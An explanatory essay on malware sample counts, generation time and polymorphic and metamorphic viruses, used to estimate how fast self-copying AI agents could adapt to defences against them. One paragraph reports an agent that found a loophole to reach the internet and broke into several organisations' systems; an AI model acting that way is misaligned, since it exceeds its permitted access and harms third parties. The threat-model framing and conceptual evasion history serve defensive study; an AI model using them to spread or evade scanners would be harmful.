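# Malware variant production and polymorphism as a benchmark for generation time in AI agents

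## What does malware have to do with generation time?

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's computers. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025), the antivirus company's yearly tally, put the average number of new malicious files at 500,000 a day for the twelve months to October 2025, or about six a second. Some malicious programs also change their appearance each time they copy themselves, and groups of related programs change what they do over months or years. The speed at which self-copying software evolves therefore depends on which of these changes is measured. The rates of six new files a second and one new behaviour every few months differ by a factor of tens of millions.

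The choice matters for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can act on a computer and might in principle copy themselves from one machine to another. If we use the wrong malware speed to estimate how soon a population of such copies could adapt to the defences against it, the estimate could be off by that same factor.

### Kinds of malware

Souppaya and Scarfone's malware guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines malware as a program that someone secretly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise undermine the victim's system. The phrase "another program" fits viruses best, because a virus copies itself by inserting its code into other programs or documents. It often lies idle until a user opens the infected file. A worm also copies itself, but it is a complete program and usually runs without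 a user starting it. Some worms enter through a flaw in a network service, and others send themselves by email. A Trojan horse is also a complete program, but it does not copy itself. It looks harmless and hides a malicious purpose.

Trojans are hard to fit into an evolutionary comparison because they don't copy themselves. If a Trojan reaches ten thousand machines, a person or a server sent out all ten thousand copies. A Trojan therefore has no offspring and, strictly speaking, no generation time.

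Souppaya and Scarfone warned that the old categories had become much less useful to people who clean up after attacks, because the cleanup is now largely the same for every category. Many attacks also combine several methods, and a website that breaks into a visitor's computer and installs tools there fits none of the classic categories. The categories still matter a good deal for studying evolution, because they distinguish malware by who does the copying. Worms have not died out either. Kaspersky identified Shai-Hulud as the first widespread worm on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made code.

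### Samples, hashes, signatures and families

A sample is one malicious or suspicious file. When a sample arrives, a security company first wants to know whether it already has that file, and it finds out by computing a hash, a short fingerprint derived from all the file's bytes. Identical files give identical hashes. If any byte changes, the whole hash changes. The example below, from Wikipedia's *Talk:SHA-1*, uses an older hash function called SHA-1 on two sentences that differ by one letter, which is one byte:

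```
...jumps over the lazy dog   2fd4e1c6 7a2d28fc ed849ee1 bb76e739 1b93eb12
...jumps over the lazy cog   de9f2c7f d25e1b3a fad3e85a 0bd17d9b 100db4b3
```

Both sentences begin "The quick brown fox", but 81 of the 160 bits in their hashes differ, about as many as one would expect from two unrelated texts. The hash therefore does not measure how much a program has changed. A company counts a sample as new when it has not seen the hash before, so adding one byte of padding produces a new sample just as a complete rewrite does.

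A signature is a pattern by which a security product recognises known malware. It can be a stretch of bytes that many samples share or, for a behavioural signature, a characteristic series of actions on the computer. One good signature can cover thousands of samples, each with a different hash. But Souppaya and Scarfone pointed out that attackers can send a different file to every victim, and that products which rely mainly on signatures cannot keep up with this. They advised defenders to use several detection methods together, in the hope that at least one would catch the malicious behaviour.

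A malware family is a group of samples that share a code base and usually an author or team. But one family may have a great many owners, because attackers can use toolkits such as Zeus to produce customized malware with little skill. A variant is a member of a family that differs from the others. It may be a file that only looks different or a program that has gained a new way of stealing passwords, and a count of variants may not distinguish between the two.

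### Generation time

Generation time is the average time from when a copy is made to when it makes its own copies. In warm, rich broth, for example, *E. coli* cells divide about every twenty minutes, which makes three generations an hour, 72 a day and 2,160 in a thirty-day month. Programs may copy themselves less regularly, which is why the definition uses an average. If a worm sends out copies one, two and six hours after arriving on a machine, its average is three hours.

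The same number of copies can come from one generation or from many. Suppose a program makes 1,024 copies of itself in a day, all directly from the original, so that every copy is one generation from the original. Suppose instead that the program is replaced by two copies, each of those is replaced by two more, and so on for ten rounds. The day again ends with 1,024 copies, but each is ten generations from the original. Someone who only collects files at the end of the day would count the same number in both cases.

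The difference matters because each generation is one round of variation and selection, in which copies come out slightly different and some survive to make copies of their own. If a variant begins as one individual in a million and leaves 10 percent more surviving copies per generation than its rivals, its ratio to the rest of the population grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It makes up half the population after about 145 generations, since 1.1¹⁴⁵ ≈ 1,000,000. That would take about two days for *E. coli* in broth and nearly five months for a program with one generation a day.

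Bigger changes can take far longer to evolve. In one laboratory experiment, a strain of *E. coli* needed many mutations and about 31,500 generations to gain the ability to feed on citrate. That many generations would take more than fourteen months at twenty minutes each without interruption, or 86 years at one a day. These figures only show how many generations fit into a period and don't guarantee that anything useful will happen in that time.

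### Cryptic and functional variation

Evolution by selection requires copying, variation among the copies, inheritance of that variation, and differences in how well the variants survive and multiply. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) lists three conditions because it treats inheritance as part of copying. That is a fair simplification for bacteria, but in software it is safer to keep the two separate, because a program can copy its working parts perfectly and still give each copy a new outward appearance that the copy does not pass on.

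A heritable change is a difference that a copy passes on to its own copies. A lineage is the line of descent from a copy to its copies, and on to theirs. Heritable changes can accumulate along a lineage. A difference that is not heritable disappears with the copy that carried it, however much it helped that copy.

Iliopoulos and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of variation. Cryptic variation changes how a program looks but not how it behaves. Functional variation changes what the program does. For example, the program may find a new way into a computer or behave like a harmless application. Once defenders have a signature for the original behaviour, they can detect all the cryptic variants with it, but a functional variant may escape.

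The same paper also claims that computer viruses cannot differ in reproductive success without functional variation, which seems too strong. If a scanner looks for particular bytes, a copy with different bytes will survive where its sibling does not, even though both behave identically. The paper itself reports a virus copy that got past most scanners after an accidental change to an inessential piece of its code. Cryptic variation cannot, however, get a program past a defender who watches behaviour, or give it a new ability. Whether variants differ in behaviour and whether they differ in survival are therefore separate questions.

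### Four tests

Here are the questions to put to any speed that someone proposes as a guide to how fast software evolves:

1. Does the copy differ from its parent?
2. Do its own copies inherit the difference?
3. Does the difference alter behaviour?
4. Does it alter how many copies survive?

For a bacterium with a mutation that lets it pump out an antibiotic, the answer to all of these questions is yes, at least while the antibiotic is present. Its DNA differs from its parent's, its daughters inherit the mutation, it does something its parent could not, and it survives where others die. If the antibiotic is removed, the answer about survival may change, because the pump still uses energy but no longer helps the cell. Survival always depends on the surroundings, which for malware include the defenses in use at the time.

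Suppose the sender of a malicious file adds one meaningless byte to it. The new file behaves the same as its parent but has a different hash, so it counts as a new sample. It will survive better if the defender blocks files by their hashes, but not if the defender watches what programs do. Whether the extra byte is inherited depends on how the file is copied. A worm that sends out its whole file will pass the byte along. A Trojan doesn't copy itself, so it has no offspring to inherit the byte, and the next file will come from the sender, who may add a different byte or none.

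Of the four, survival is probably the hardest to judge from security companies' records. According to AV-TEST's *Malware*, a running tally by a German testing institute, many samples are active only for a short time and only a few pose a lasting threat. Strong selection may explain some of this, but a file can also vanish because its sender had moved on to the next one, in which case its disappearance is weak evidence of how fit it was.

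A rate that fails one of these tests can still measure something real, such as how hard attackers are working or how often a program scrambles its own code. But it doesn't measure the pace of evolution, because selection can only build on differences that are passed on to later copies.

### AI agents, and why malware is the obvious comparison

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and stored notes to pursue tasks. At each turn, the model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then produces the next action, such as a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model. The model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. The scaffold is the program code, tools and standing instructions around the model. The stored notes are text that the agent saves from one task to use in later ones. An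 agent that copied itself would have to get some combination of weights, scaffold and notes working in a new place, and the copy could differ from its parent in any of them.

Agents have already been involved in security incidents. IT-Online's *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (2026), which reports Kaspersky's forecasts for the coming year, describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent found a loophole that let it reach the internet and broke into the systems of several organisations. Kaspersky also expects attacks through AI agents to become commonplace, with human attackers setting the goals and supervising. But this forecast is about agents as tools for attackers, and agents can be used heavily without copying themselves. Measuring a generation time directly would require a record of agents whose copies made further copies.

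Malware is the obvious comparison because it is the one kind of self-copying software with decades of field records. AV-TEST's cumulative malware count goes back to 1984. Researchers have also evolved self-copying programs in simulations for many years, but they give those programs a programming language that tolerates random changes and an environment that rewards particular behaviours. Malware has to run on ordinary computers whose owners are trying to remove it, and an agent that spread without permission would face much the same conditions.

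Still, the comparison is weak where people make the changes to malware. As far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew in 2011, humans had engineered every new computer virus. If that is still mostly true, much of the malware record reflects how fast people write and release software, whereas an agent that can program might change its own copies.

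## How many new malware samples appear each day, and what is being counted?

The daily file count is the fastest rate quoted for malware. Kaspersky's average of 500,000 malicious files a day was 7 percent higher than the year before, which puts the earlier average at about 467,000. AV-TEST registers more than 450,000 a day. The two organisations' figures are close partly by luck, because they count different things.

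Kaspersky's figure counts "malicious files detected by Kaspersky security solutions", according to a chart caption. It is unclear from the caption whether a file detected on Monday and again on Friday counts once or twice. The count excludes any malicious file that Kaspersky's products have not yet recognised. AV-TEST's figure includes potentially unwanted applications, which fall short of outright malware but may, for example, fill the screen with advertisements or collect more data about the user than they need. A company that left them out would report a lower number from the same files.

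Both figures count distinct files, not attacks or infected computers, so if a thousand people receive identical copies of one file, the count rises by one. Kaspersky also reported that detections of password stealers rose by 59 percent and of spyware by 51 percent in the year when daily files rose by 7 percent. The total therefore showed little sign of a large shift in what attackers were after.

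### How a file enters a count

Antivirus vendors find some files through their products on customers' devices. The product sends a file's hash to the vendor's central service, which returns what the vendor knows about the file. Depending on the customer's privacy settings, the vendor may then collect the file itself or only the hash.

Companies also get files from each other. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) describes a security company that drew on up to 17 outside sources, including computer emergency response teams, malware-tracking services, partner companies and customers. Another source was VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with up to 70 antivirus engines. Each company checks hashes against its own records, so the same file can be new at ten companies on the same day, and adding up their counts would count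 it ten times.

Repeat submissions can inflate a count too. For *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) collected the site's stream of scan reports for a year. In the last month, when they kept every report, VirusTotal produced an average of 1.68 million reports a day on 1.49 million different files, of which 1.03 million were new to the site. The number of reports was more than 60 percent higher than the number of new file hashes.

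Many of the new files were probably harmless, since 53 percent of them were not flagged by any engine on first submission. The count of new malware also depends on how many engines must agree that a file is malicious. Of the 1.03 million new files a day, about 483,000 (47 percent) count as malware if one engine's verdict is enough, and about 422,000 (41 percent) if four must agree.

The totals also vary with people's working habits, so a drop is not good evidence that malware is evolving more slowly. The company in the study by Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues received 8.35 percent more files on weekdays than at weekends, probably because many of its sources were businesses. Its weekly intake fell from 8.7 million files in mid-November 2015 to 4.7 million three weeks later. VirusTotal's volume declined between 2019 and 2021, and van Liebergen and colleagues suspected that some vendors had started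 to share less.

Each organisation also sees only a small part of what exists. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's files with records from tens of millions of Windows devices that used one large vendor's antivirus product. Of the VirusTotal files that at least one engine had detected, only 1.8 percent also appeared on those devices. The vendor had detected 11.9 million malicious files that were not in the year's VirusTotal reports. The researchers looked up a random million of these and found that 89 percent had never reached VirusTotal. The worldwide number of new malicious files is therefore larger than any one count, though nobody knows by how much.

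### One day's files, taken apart

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues spent months sorting the files that their company received on a single day, Wednesday 18 November 2015. They chose a busy day on purpose, taking the busiest week of that quarter and the weekday that brought in the most files over a year. These were the main results:

| What they counted | Number of files |
|---|---|
| Files with a hash new to the company | 1,261,882 |
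| Windows programs among them | 172,612 |
| Windows programs with a family name (1,057 families) | 118,605 |
| Files with the family name Allaple | 54,097 |
| Programs grouped by behaviour, without Allaple (1,853 clusters) | 58,018 |
| Programs whose behaviour matched no cluster, without Allaple | 6,846 |

The researchers first sorted the files by type. About half were in the format that Windows uses for programs and program components, and the rest included PDFs, web pages and multimedia files. Some 265,000 files, a fifth of the day's intake, were pieces of firmware, the software that starts a computer before Windows loads. They were there because VirusTotal had recently opened a firmware analysis service, uploaded a great deal of firmware and asked vendors to do the same. The researchers set aside the firmware and the shared libraries, which hold code for other programs to use. That left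 172,612 Windows programs, or 13.7 percent of the new hashes.

Antivirus vendors often give the same malware family different names, so the researchers next used a tool called AVClass, which compares the vendors' labels and picks the most likely family. It assigned a family name to 69 percent of the files. Almost half of the named files belonged to Allaple, a worm that changes its bytes from copy to copy. Another 16,328 belonged to the virus Virut, which produces new hashes even if its own code stays the same, because every program it infects becomes a different file. The ten largest families accounted for 77 percent of the named files, and the other 1,047 families averaged 26 files each.

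Family names come from antivirus labels, which can be wrong or vague, so the researchers also ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. They obtained reports on 168,817 of them. The sandbox detected a further 4,098 Allaple files among those that VirusTotal had never received. But 32,532 programs without a family name showed no malicious behaviour. The researchers estimated that 27,251 of these needed a user to click on something, lacked a component, contained errors or were corrupt. A corrupt file may not run at all, but it still has its own hash and so counts as a new sample.

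To group the remaining programs by behaviour, the researchers converted each sandbox report to a standard form, which listed details such as the files the program had created and the internet addresses it had contacted, and computed a fuzzy hash of the result. A fuzzy hash gives similar results for similar texts, unlike an ordinary hash, so the distance between two hashes shows roughly how much the reports differ. The researchers put reports that were close enough together into the same cluster. In total, 58,018 programs fell into clusters, with an average of about 31 per cluster.

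The clustering excluded Allaple because its sandbox traces were so easy to identify. If we added its 58,195 files as one more cluster and counted each of the 6,846 unmatched programs as a separate behaviour, about 123,000 programs would reduce to 8,700 behaviours, an average of 14 files each.

This ratio is rough. The researchers chose a strict distance limit that seldom joined unrelated reports but could miss a large share of the true matches, so one behaviour may be spread over several clusters. Some clusters also grouped unrelated programs because they had done the same few ordinary things in the sandbox. This was one reason that analysts who examined several files from the same cluster reached different verdicts in 14 percent of the clusters.

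After automatic sorting, 26,192 programs still needed human attention. Six analysts examined random selections from them, and the researchers estimated that 63 to 72 percent of the group were benign. They estimated that only 5,400 to 7,600 were working malicious programs, about half a percent of the day's new hashes. Some of those were not new kinds of malware, since the analysts could name the family of roughly half the malicious files that had a clear record of behaviour.

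So most of the new hashes did not represent new behaviour. But the study covers only one day, so it can't show how fast new behaviour appears. A cluster found on 18 November might have been a week old or many years old, and Allaple and Virut had both been around for over ten years. The researchers also couldn't tell from a file's hash or sandbox report whether the file had passed any of its differences on to its own copies.

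### A year of VirusTotal

The study by van Liebergen and colleagues is newer and much larger, covering 235 million files from December 2020 to December 2021. For the first eleven months, the researchers kept only reports in which at least one engine had flagged the file. They stored the reports but not the files, so they could not run the programs and group them by behaviour as Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues had done.

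Their results on families were still similar. A newer version of AVClass assigned family names to 64 percent of the files, and it could name 62 percent of the new files from their first scan. Most of the new hashes therefore belonged to families that antivirus companies already knew. The tool produced 74,360 names, but more than half applied to only one file each. After checking some of the names by hand, the researchers estimated that about 33,800 were real families. Only 4,900 names covered 100 files or more.

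The reports also included a structural fingerprint that VirusTotal computes from features such as a program's size, its sections and the outside functions it uses. Files with different bytes can have the same structural fingerprint. About 220 million files had one, but there were only 17.4 million different fingerprints, or about 13 files for each on average. This shows that many of the new files were built almost alike. The number of different fingerprints is not a count of behaviours, since an attacker can rearrange a program without changing what it does.

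The study compares file counts with presence on the antivirus vendor's devices. Virlock was one of the largest families on VirusTotal, with 7.9 million files, but the vendor found it on only 3,300 devices. An unwanted program called Dotsetupio had 198 files in the comparison and was on 1.1 million devices. Ranking the two by number of hashes would therefore reverse their order by number of the vendor's devices.

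The totals also differed. In the last month of the study, the vendor's product raised alerts about 1.9 million malicious files on 905,000 devices, or roughly 60,000 files a day. VirusTotal received 14.8 million files that at least four engines flagged as malicious, or about 460,000 a day. The researchers thought people use VirusTotal mainly to share suspicious files, which would explain the higher count. Families that frequently change their bytes also make up a larger share of collected hashes than of infected machines.

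### How long a hash stays in view

Two figures make malware hashes look extremely short-lived. Verizon, an American telecommunications company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches, reported in 2015 that 70 to 90 percent of malware samples were unique to one organisation. In 2016 it reported that 99 percent of malware hashes were seen for 58 seconds or less. Both figures are about a decade old and should be treated as historical.

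The 58-second figure is better understood as the time during which sensors came across a malicious program's hash than as the program's lifetime. If a sensor sees a file only once, the measured time is close to zero, however long the program goes on running. For example, a Trojan might pass a company's mail filter once and then steal passwords from an office computer for three months, but the filter's records would show its hash only at the moment it passed through.

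Later data also show that most hashes turn up rarely. Van Liebergen and colleagues had only one report for 82 percent of their files over the whole year. But some files existed for much longer than a minute. Of the 2.1 million detected files that were new to VirusTotal and also appeared on the vendor's devices, 12 percent had been on a device at least three months before anyone uploaded them. These files may not be typical, since few files appeared in both places.

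Ordinary software also produces files that exist on only one machine. Van Liebergen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 94 percent of the files in one set of antivirus records each appeared on only one device. Among these, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. A malicious file unique to one organisation may come from an attacker who makes a new version for each victim, but its uniqueness alone does not establish that.

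### Why births give no generation time

If every new malicious file were the offspring of an earlier one, the daily count would be a number of births. To get a generation time from it, we would also need to know how many copies are alive.

Call the number of live copies N and the number of births a day B. In a steady population, B copies also disappear each day. The average copy makes B/N new copies a day, which means one new copy every N/B days. If copies multiply and disappear at constant rates throughout their lives, this is also the generation time:

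T = N / B

To see why, write b for the daily rate B/N. The chance that a copy survives to age a is e^(−ba), and while it survives it makes b copies a day. The average age at which it makes them is therefore

T = ∫ a · b · e^(−ba) da = 1/b = N/B

where the integral runs over all ages from zero upwards. Here is what the formula gives for 500,000 births a day:

| Live copies (N) | Generation time (T) | Generations in a year |
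|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 days | about 180 |
| 10 million | 20 days | about 18 |
| 50 million | 100 days | fewer than 4 |

Every row is compatible with the same number of births, and nobody knows N. AV-TEST's running total can't be used as N because it includes every file registered since 1984, whether or not any copy still exists. Antivirus alerts don't give N either, because an alert usually means that a copy has been removed or that its removal has begun, and the copies that survive are mostly ones that no product has detected.

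Even a perfect census would not be enough to calculate the generation time if copies did not multiply at a constant rate. If each worm in a steady population copied itself once, an hour after it arrived, and then sat idle until someone removed it on the tenth day, N/B would be ten days, the lifespan of each copy, but the generation time would be one hour. The formula also fails during an outbreak, because births outnumber deaths and the population is not steady.

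B is also a problem, because it should be the number of copies made each day, whereas Kaspersky and AV-TEST count files. Dotsetupio reached more than a million devices with 198 different files, so a count of hashes would miss almost all of its copies. The count would be closer for Allaple, whose copies have different hashes, but Allaple makes several copies on the same machine and security companies collect only some of them.

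Most of the files in the daily counts probably do not copy themselves, though some collections contain a large share that do. On the day that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied, two self-copying families, Allaple and Virut, made up about 43 percent of the Windows programs. Seven of the ten largest Windows families on VirusTotal in 2021 were worms or viruses, but van Liebergen and colleagues found that such families did not dominate the site's files as a whole. The password stealers and spyware that grew fastest in Kaspersky's figures for 2025 are usually Trojans, which do not copy themselves. For files that do not copy themselves, N/B could at most give the average time a file remains in use.

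## How does polymorphic code change with each copy?

Allaple's copies have different hashes because the worm encrypts itself differently each time it makes a copy. Encryption scrambles a program's bytes using a number called a key, so the program looks meaningless until it is unscrambled with the key. Virus writers began using encryption to hide the byte patterns that scanners search for. Over about fifteen years, they moved from simple scrambling to programs that rewrite their own code, largely because antivirus products improved.

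### Encrypted viruses with a fixed decryptor

The first viruses that infected program files spread identical copies of themselves. This made them easy to detect, because one signature taken from a virus's code would match every copy (Nachenberg, 1997, *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*).

Cascade, a virus of the late 1980s, was the first to use encryption, according to Virus Bulletin (1990), a magazine for antivirus specialists. An encrypted virus has two parts. The body, which is stored scrambled in the infected file, copies the virus and does any damage the author intended. The decryptor is a short piece of readable code that unscrambles the body when someone runs the file.

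When an encrypted virus copies itself, its body is already decrypted in memory. Most encrypted viruses then choose a new key, encrypt a copy of the body with it, and attach the encrypted copy and the decryptor to another program. The body looks different in the new file, but only the key changes in the decryptor. In Cascade, part of the encryption depended on the length of the program being infected, so copies looked different in programs of different lengths.

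In response, defenders took their signatures from the decryptor. It was usually distinctive enough, but it was short, and short signatures are more likely to appear by chance in harmless programs. Scanners therefore also tried a few simple ways of undoing the encryption to check for a known virus underneath.

### A small stock of decryptors

Some virus writers then gave their viruses several decryptors. Specialists call such viruses oligomorphic, from the Greek for "few forms". An oligomorphic virus copies itself as before, but also selects or assembles one decryptor from its stock, so each copy has a scrambled body and one of a limited number of decryptors.

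If a virus has only a small stock of decryptors, defenders can write a signature for each one. Skulason recalls in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* that many antivirus companies dealt with Whale, a 1990 virus, by using a fairly large set of search strings. Memorial, a later virus that ran on Windows 95, could build 96 different decryptors. Ször and Ferrie (2001), in *Hunting for Metamorphic*, thought that writing signatures for all of them was possible but impractical. Most products instead decrypted Memorial's body, because it was the same in every copy. Even so, some of the products they tested missed a few copies.

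### Polymorphic engines

The stages overlapped. A few months before Whale appeared, the American programmer Mark Washburn wrote 1260, generally regarded as the first polymorphic virus. For each copy, 1260 scattered a random number of do-nothing instructions among the working instructions of its decryptor, and it sometimes changed the order of the working ones too. Virus Bulletin found in March 1990 that the longest run of bytes common to all infected files was three bytes, far too short for a signature. The magazine suggested looking at the structure of the file instead. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the decryptor's working instructions were always close to that point.

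The same analysis traced 1260 to an older virus called Vienna, which Washburn had used as his starting point. Vienna's code had appeared in a book with some deliberate alterations, which were still in 1260's body. The decryptor could not have revealed this ancestry because it was different in every copy.

Symantec's 1996 paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* dates the first widespread polymorphic infections to 1991 and attributes them to the viruses Tequila and Maltese Amoeba. In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger gave other writers his Mutation Engine, which they could add to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. Chris Pile wrote a similar engine called SMEG, and in 1995 a British court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for the viruses he had made with it.

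This kind of engine travels inside the virus. When someone runs an infected program, the decryptor unscrambles both the body and the engine. The virus finds another program to infect and copies itself and the engine in memory. The engine then generates a new decryptor at random, and the virus encrypts the copy to match and attaches both to the target. The resulting file may share no usable byte pattern with its parent, but it decrypts to the same body and engine.

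Nachenberg wrote that polymorphic viruses "do not mutate at all", meaning that they don't alter their working code at random, as a biological virus does. A random alteration would probably crash the infected program, and the user would notice. A polymorphic engine avoids this by almost always producing decryptors that work, though Skulason mentions a SMEG virus that occasionally made corrupt copies that could not spread. But because the body of the virus never changes, it also can't gain a useful alteration by chance.

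At first, defenders wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus, which could take days or months. In the mid-1990s, several companies adopted a more general method. The scanner loads a suspicious file into an emulator, a simulated computer where the file can run without doing harm. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the virus's decryptor restores the body in the emulator's memory, and the scanner searches that memory for the signature of a known body. The decryptor's form hardly matters because the virus decrypts itself.

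The scanner still has to decide how long to let each file run. According to Nachenberg, five minutes per program would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no user would wait that long. If the scanner stopped after fifteen instructions, a virus could escape by starting with do-nothing instructions. Even so, researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while an elaborate engine took its author weeks or months to write. Perriot writes in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* that emulation is widely regarded as the most powerful defence against polymorphism.

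### Allaple's many copies on one machine

Allaple is a polymorphic worm that encrypts each copy of itself differently. It spreads across local networks by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in Windows network services. On an infected machine, it also searches the disk for web pages. When it finds one, it writes another copy of itself to the disk under a random name and adds a reference to that copy in the page, so opening the page may start the worm again.

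One infected machine can hold many Allaple files, all with different hashes. Suppose the worm finds 400 web pages on a machine, writes a copy for each, and sends one more copy to a neighbouring computer. It has produced 401 new hashes but infected only one new machine, and most of the 400 local copies may never run. If a single running worm made all the copies, they are all one generation away from it.

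A polymorphic program changes its appearance with each copy, so counting its different appearances gives, at best, the number of copies rather than the number of generations.

### What a copy inherits

Consider a simple polymorphic program whose key is a whole number from 0 to 255. It encrypts text by moving each letter forward through the alphabet by the number of places in the key, starting again at A after Z. A parent with key 17 makes two children and draws a new key at random for each. The keys happen to be 203 and 88. Here is what happens to the word COPY, which stands for the program's body:

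| Program | Key | Encrypted body | Decrypted body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 17 | TFGP | COPY |
| First child | 203 | XJKT | COPY |
| Second child | 88 | MYZI | COPY |

The children inherit COPY and the procedure for drawing keys, but nothing about XJKT or MYZI comes from TFGP. If the parent's key had been 150, the children could have drawn the same keys and would have looked the same. When the first child makes its own copies, it will again draw keys at random, and 203 will be no more likely to come up than any other number.

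Animal and plant breeders have an equation for how far selection shifts a trait in one generation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the individuals that reproduce minus the average for the whole population. The response, R, is the next generation's average minus the present generation's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on to their offspring, from 0 to 1. For programs with a single parent, we can estimate h² as the slope of the best-fit line when offspring's values are plotted against their parents'.

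Suppose the hens in a flock weigh 2 kg on average, and a farmer breeds only from birds that average 2.5 kg. The selection differential is 0.5 kg. If the heritability of weight is 0.4, the response is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 kg, and the next generation will average 2.2 kg. The rest of the parents' extra weight came from things like better feeding, which their chicks do not inherit.

Now suppose that a scanner happens to recognise every copy of our polymorphic program with a key below 128. In a large population the keys average 127.5 before the scan. The survivors have keys from 128 to 255, which average 191.5, so the selection differential is 64. This is strong selection, since half the population has gone. But the survivors' children draw their keys afresh, so h² = 0 and

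R = 0 × 64 = 0

The next generation's keys again average 127.5, and the scanner catches half of them. If each copy had kept its parent's key, h² would have been 1, the next generation's keys would have averaged 191.5, and the scanner would have caught none of them.

With behaviour, the difficulty is the reverse. Every copy inherits the body exactly, but all the bodies are the same, so the copies that survive behave no differently from the ones that don't. The selection differential for behaviour is therefore zero, and so is the response. (Heritability has no value here, because there is no variation for parents to pass on a share of.)

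Relatives can also look alike without inheritance. Skulason describes "slow" polymorphic viruses, in which all the copies made on one machine appear to have the same decryptor, but the virus switches to another on a different machine or day. Someone who plotted offspring against parents on a single computer would find a perfect match and conclude that the decryptor was heritable, but the match would disappear when the virus moved to another computer. Breeders have to guard against the same mistake, since a cow and her calf may resemble each other partly because they live on the same farm.

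### Metamorphic code

Metamorphic viruses inherit some of their appearance because each virus makes a new copy by rewriting its own working code. It replaces some instructions with others that have the same effect, reorders some parts, and adds or removes instructions that do nothing. The new program is meant to do the same things as the old one. It needs no decryptor, though some metamorphic viruses add one.

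Early examples changed little from copy to copy. Regswap, from December 1998, changed only which registers (the processor's small storage slots) its instructions used. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. But the code within each subroutine stayed the same, so scanners could still find it with search strings.

Evol, which appeared two months after Ghost, is better evidence that such changes can build up. Ször and Ferrie found that a signature based on certain constant values in its code would detect nothing beyond the third generation. If each copy had been rewritten from the same original, the signature should have worked equally well in every generation. It failed because each copy started from code that its parent had already altered.

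Zmist, released in early 2001 by a Russian virus writer known as Zombie, takes apart the program it infects, inserts itself among the program's instructions and puts everything back together. Ször and Ferrie counted it among the most complex viruses ever written, but they saw no crashes when they let it replicate in tests. Zmist changes fairly slowly because it rewrites its body only once on each machine. The infected files on one computer therefore contain versions of the same rewritten body, so a generation of changes to the body corresponds more closely to one machine than to one file.

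Repeated rewriting can make a program grow. If every generation were 20 percent longer than the last, the tenth would be about six times the original length, since 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. Simile, a 2002 virus also known as Etap, was designed to avoid this. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) describes how Simile first shrinks the previous generation's code by replacing groups of instructions with simpler equivalents and discarding instructions that do nothing. It then rearranges the result and expands it again with random choices. This took a lot of programming. 3OHA's *The malsource dataset* (2021), which summarizes a study of malware source code, lists Simile at 10,917 lines, at a time when most of the samples studied had several thousand.

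How thoroughly a metamorphic engine shrinks its code before rewriting it also affects how many of its changes in appearance are inherited. If shrinking reduced every copy to the same simple form before the random expansion, a child's code would not depend on the particular form of its parent's, and h² would be zero, as it is for a polymorphic key. If shrinking left some of the parent's alterations in place, the child would inherit those, and h² would be between 0 and 1.

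A metamorphic virus has no constant body for a scanner to find after decryption, so defenders need other methods. One is to run the virus in an emulator until it has to assemble something recognisable. Evol, for example, disguises its fixed data but must rebuild that data in memory just before using it, so a scanner that stops the emulator at the right moment can find it. Fiñones and Fernandez favoured undoing the engine's changes by reducing the code to a simple form close to the first generation, then comparing that with a known sample. They considered this method ideal for Simile but very hard to build.

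Behavioural signatures also still work because, as Iliopoulos and colleagues point out, even the most sophisticated metamorphic viruses keep their functions intact. The engine's author tries to prevent rewriting mistakes that change the behaviour, but one could still occur, and if the altered copy still worked, its own copies could inherit the mistake.

### Does selection on appearance achieve anything?

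An obvious objection is that appearance does affect survival. Virus writers would hardly have spent months on engines if it didn't.

Ször and Ferrie recall that in tests of the first scanners to face the Mutation Engine, most products missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 percent. They warned that if users kept replacing the detected files with clean backups, the proportion of infected files missed on a machine could eventually reach 100 percent.

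To see how, imagine 100 infected programs on one computer and a scanner that misses a tenth of all new copies. The first scan finds 90 of them, the user restores those 90 from backups, and the virus infects them all again. Of the 90 new copies the scanner misses nine, so 19 programs now carry an infection that it can't see. If the same thing happens every time, the undetected share after n scans is

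1 − 0.9ⁿ

which reaches 90 percent after 22 scans. By then the virus population on that machine looks as if it has become resistant to the scanner. But when one of the surviving copies infects a program on a new machine, the engine generates a new decryptor, and the scanner has its usual 90 percent chance of recognising it. The survivors built up because the scanner never removed them, and they did not pass their good luck on.

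Polymorphic viruses did pass on their engine to every copy. Suppose two viruses are equally common and identical except that one has an engine. If a scanner removes 90 percent of the plain virus's copies and 10 percent of the polymorphic one's, the polymorphic virus will rise from half the population to 90 percent in a single round. Selection on appearance can therefore favour viruses with engines over those without, even though it can't favour any particular appearance an engine produces.

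There is little historical evidence that polymorphic engines helped viruses spread. Antivirus researchers told Symantec in 1996 that about 5 percent of the more than 8,000 known viruses were polymorphic. In a survey that year, two polymorphic viruses, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common, or 10 percent of the list. We would expect this higher share if engines helped viruses spread, but two viruses are far too few to show that they did, and both may have spread well for other reasons. Only 20 polymorphic viruses were in general circulation by the middle of 1996, up from 16 a year earlier.

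People also reused polymorphic engines in different viruses. Dark Avenger's engine was available to anyone who wanted it, and 3OHA lists two viruses, Antares and Vampiro, that share an engine. So an engine may be common because it protects viruses well or because it was easy to get.

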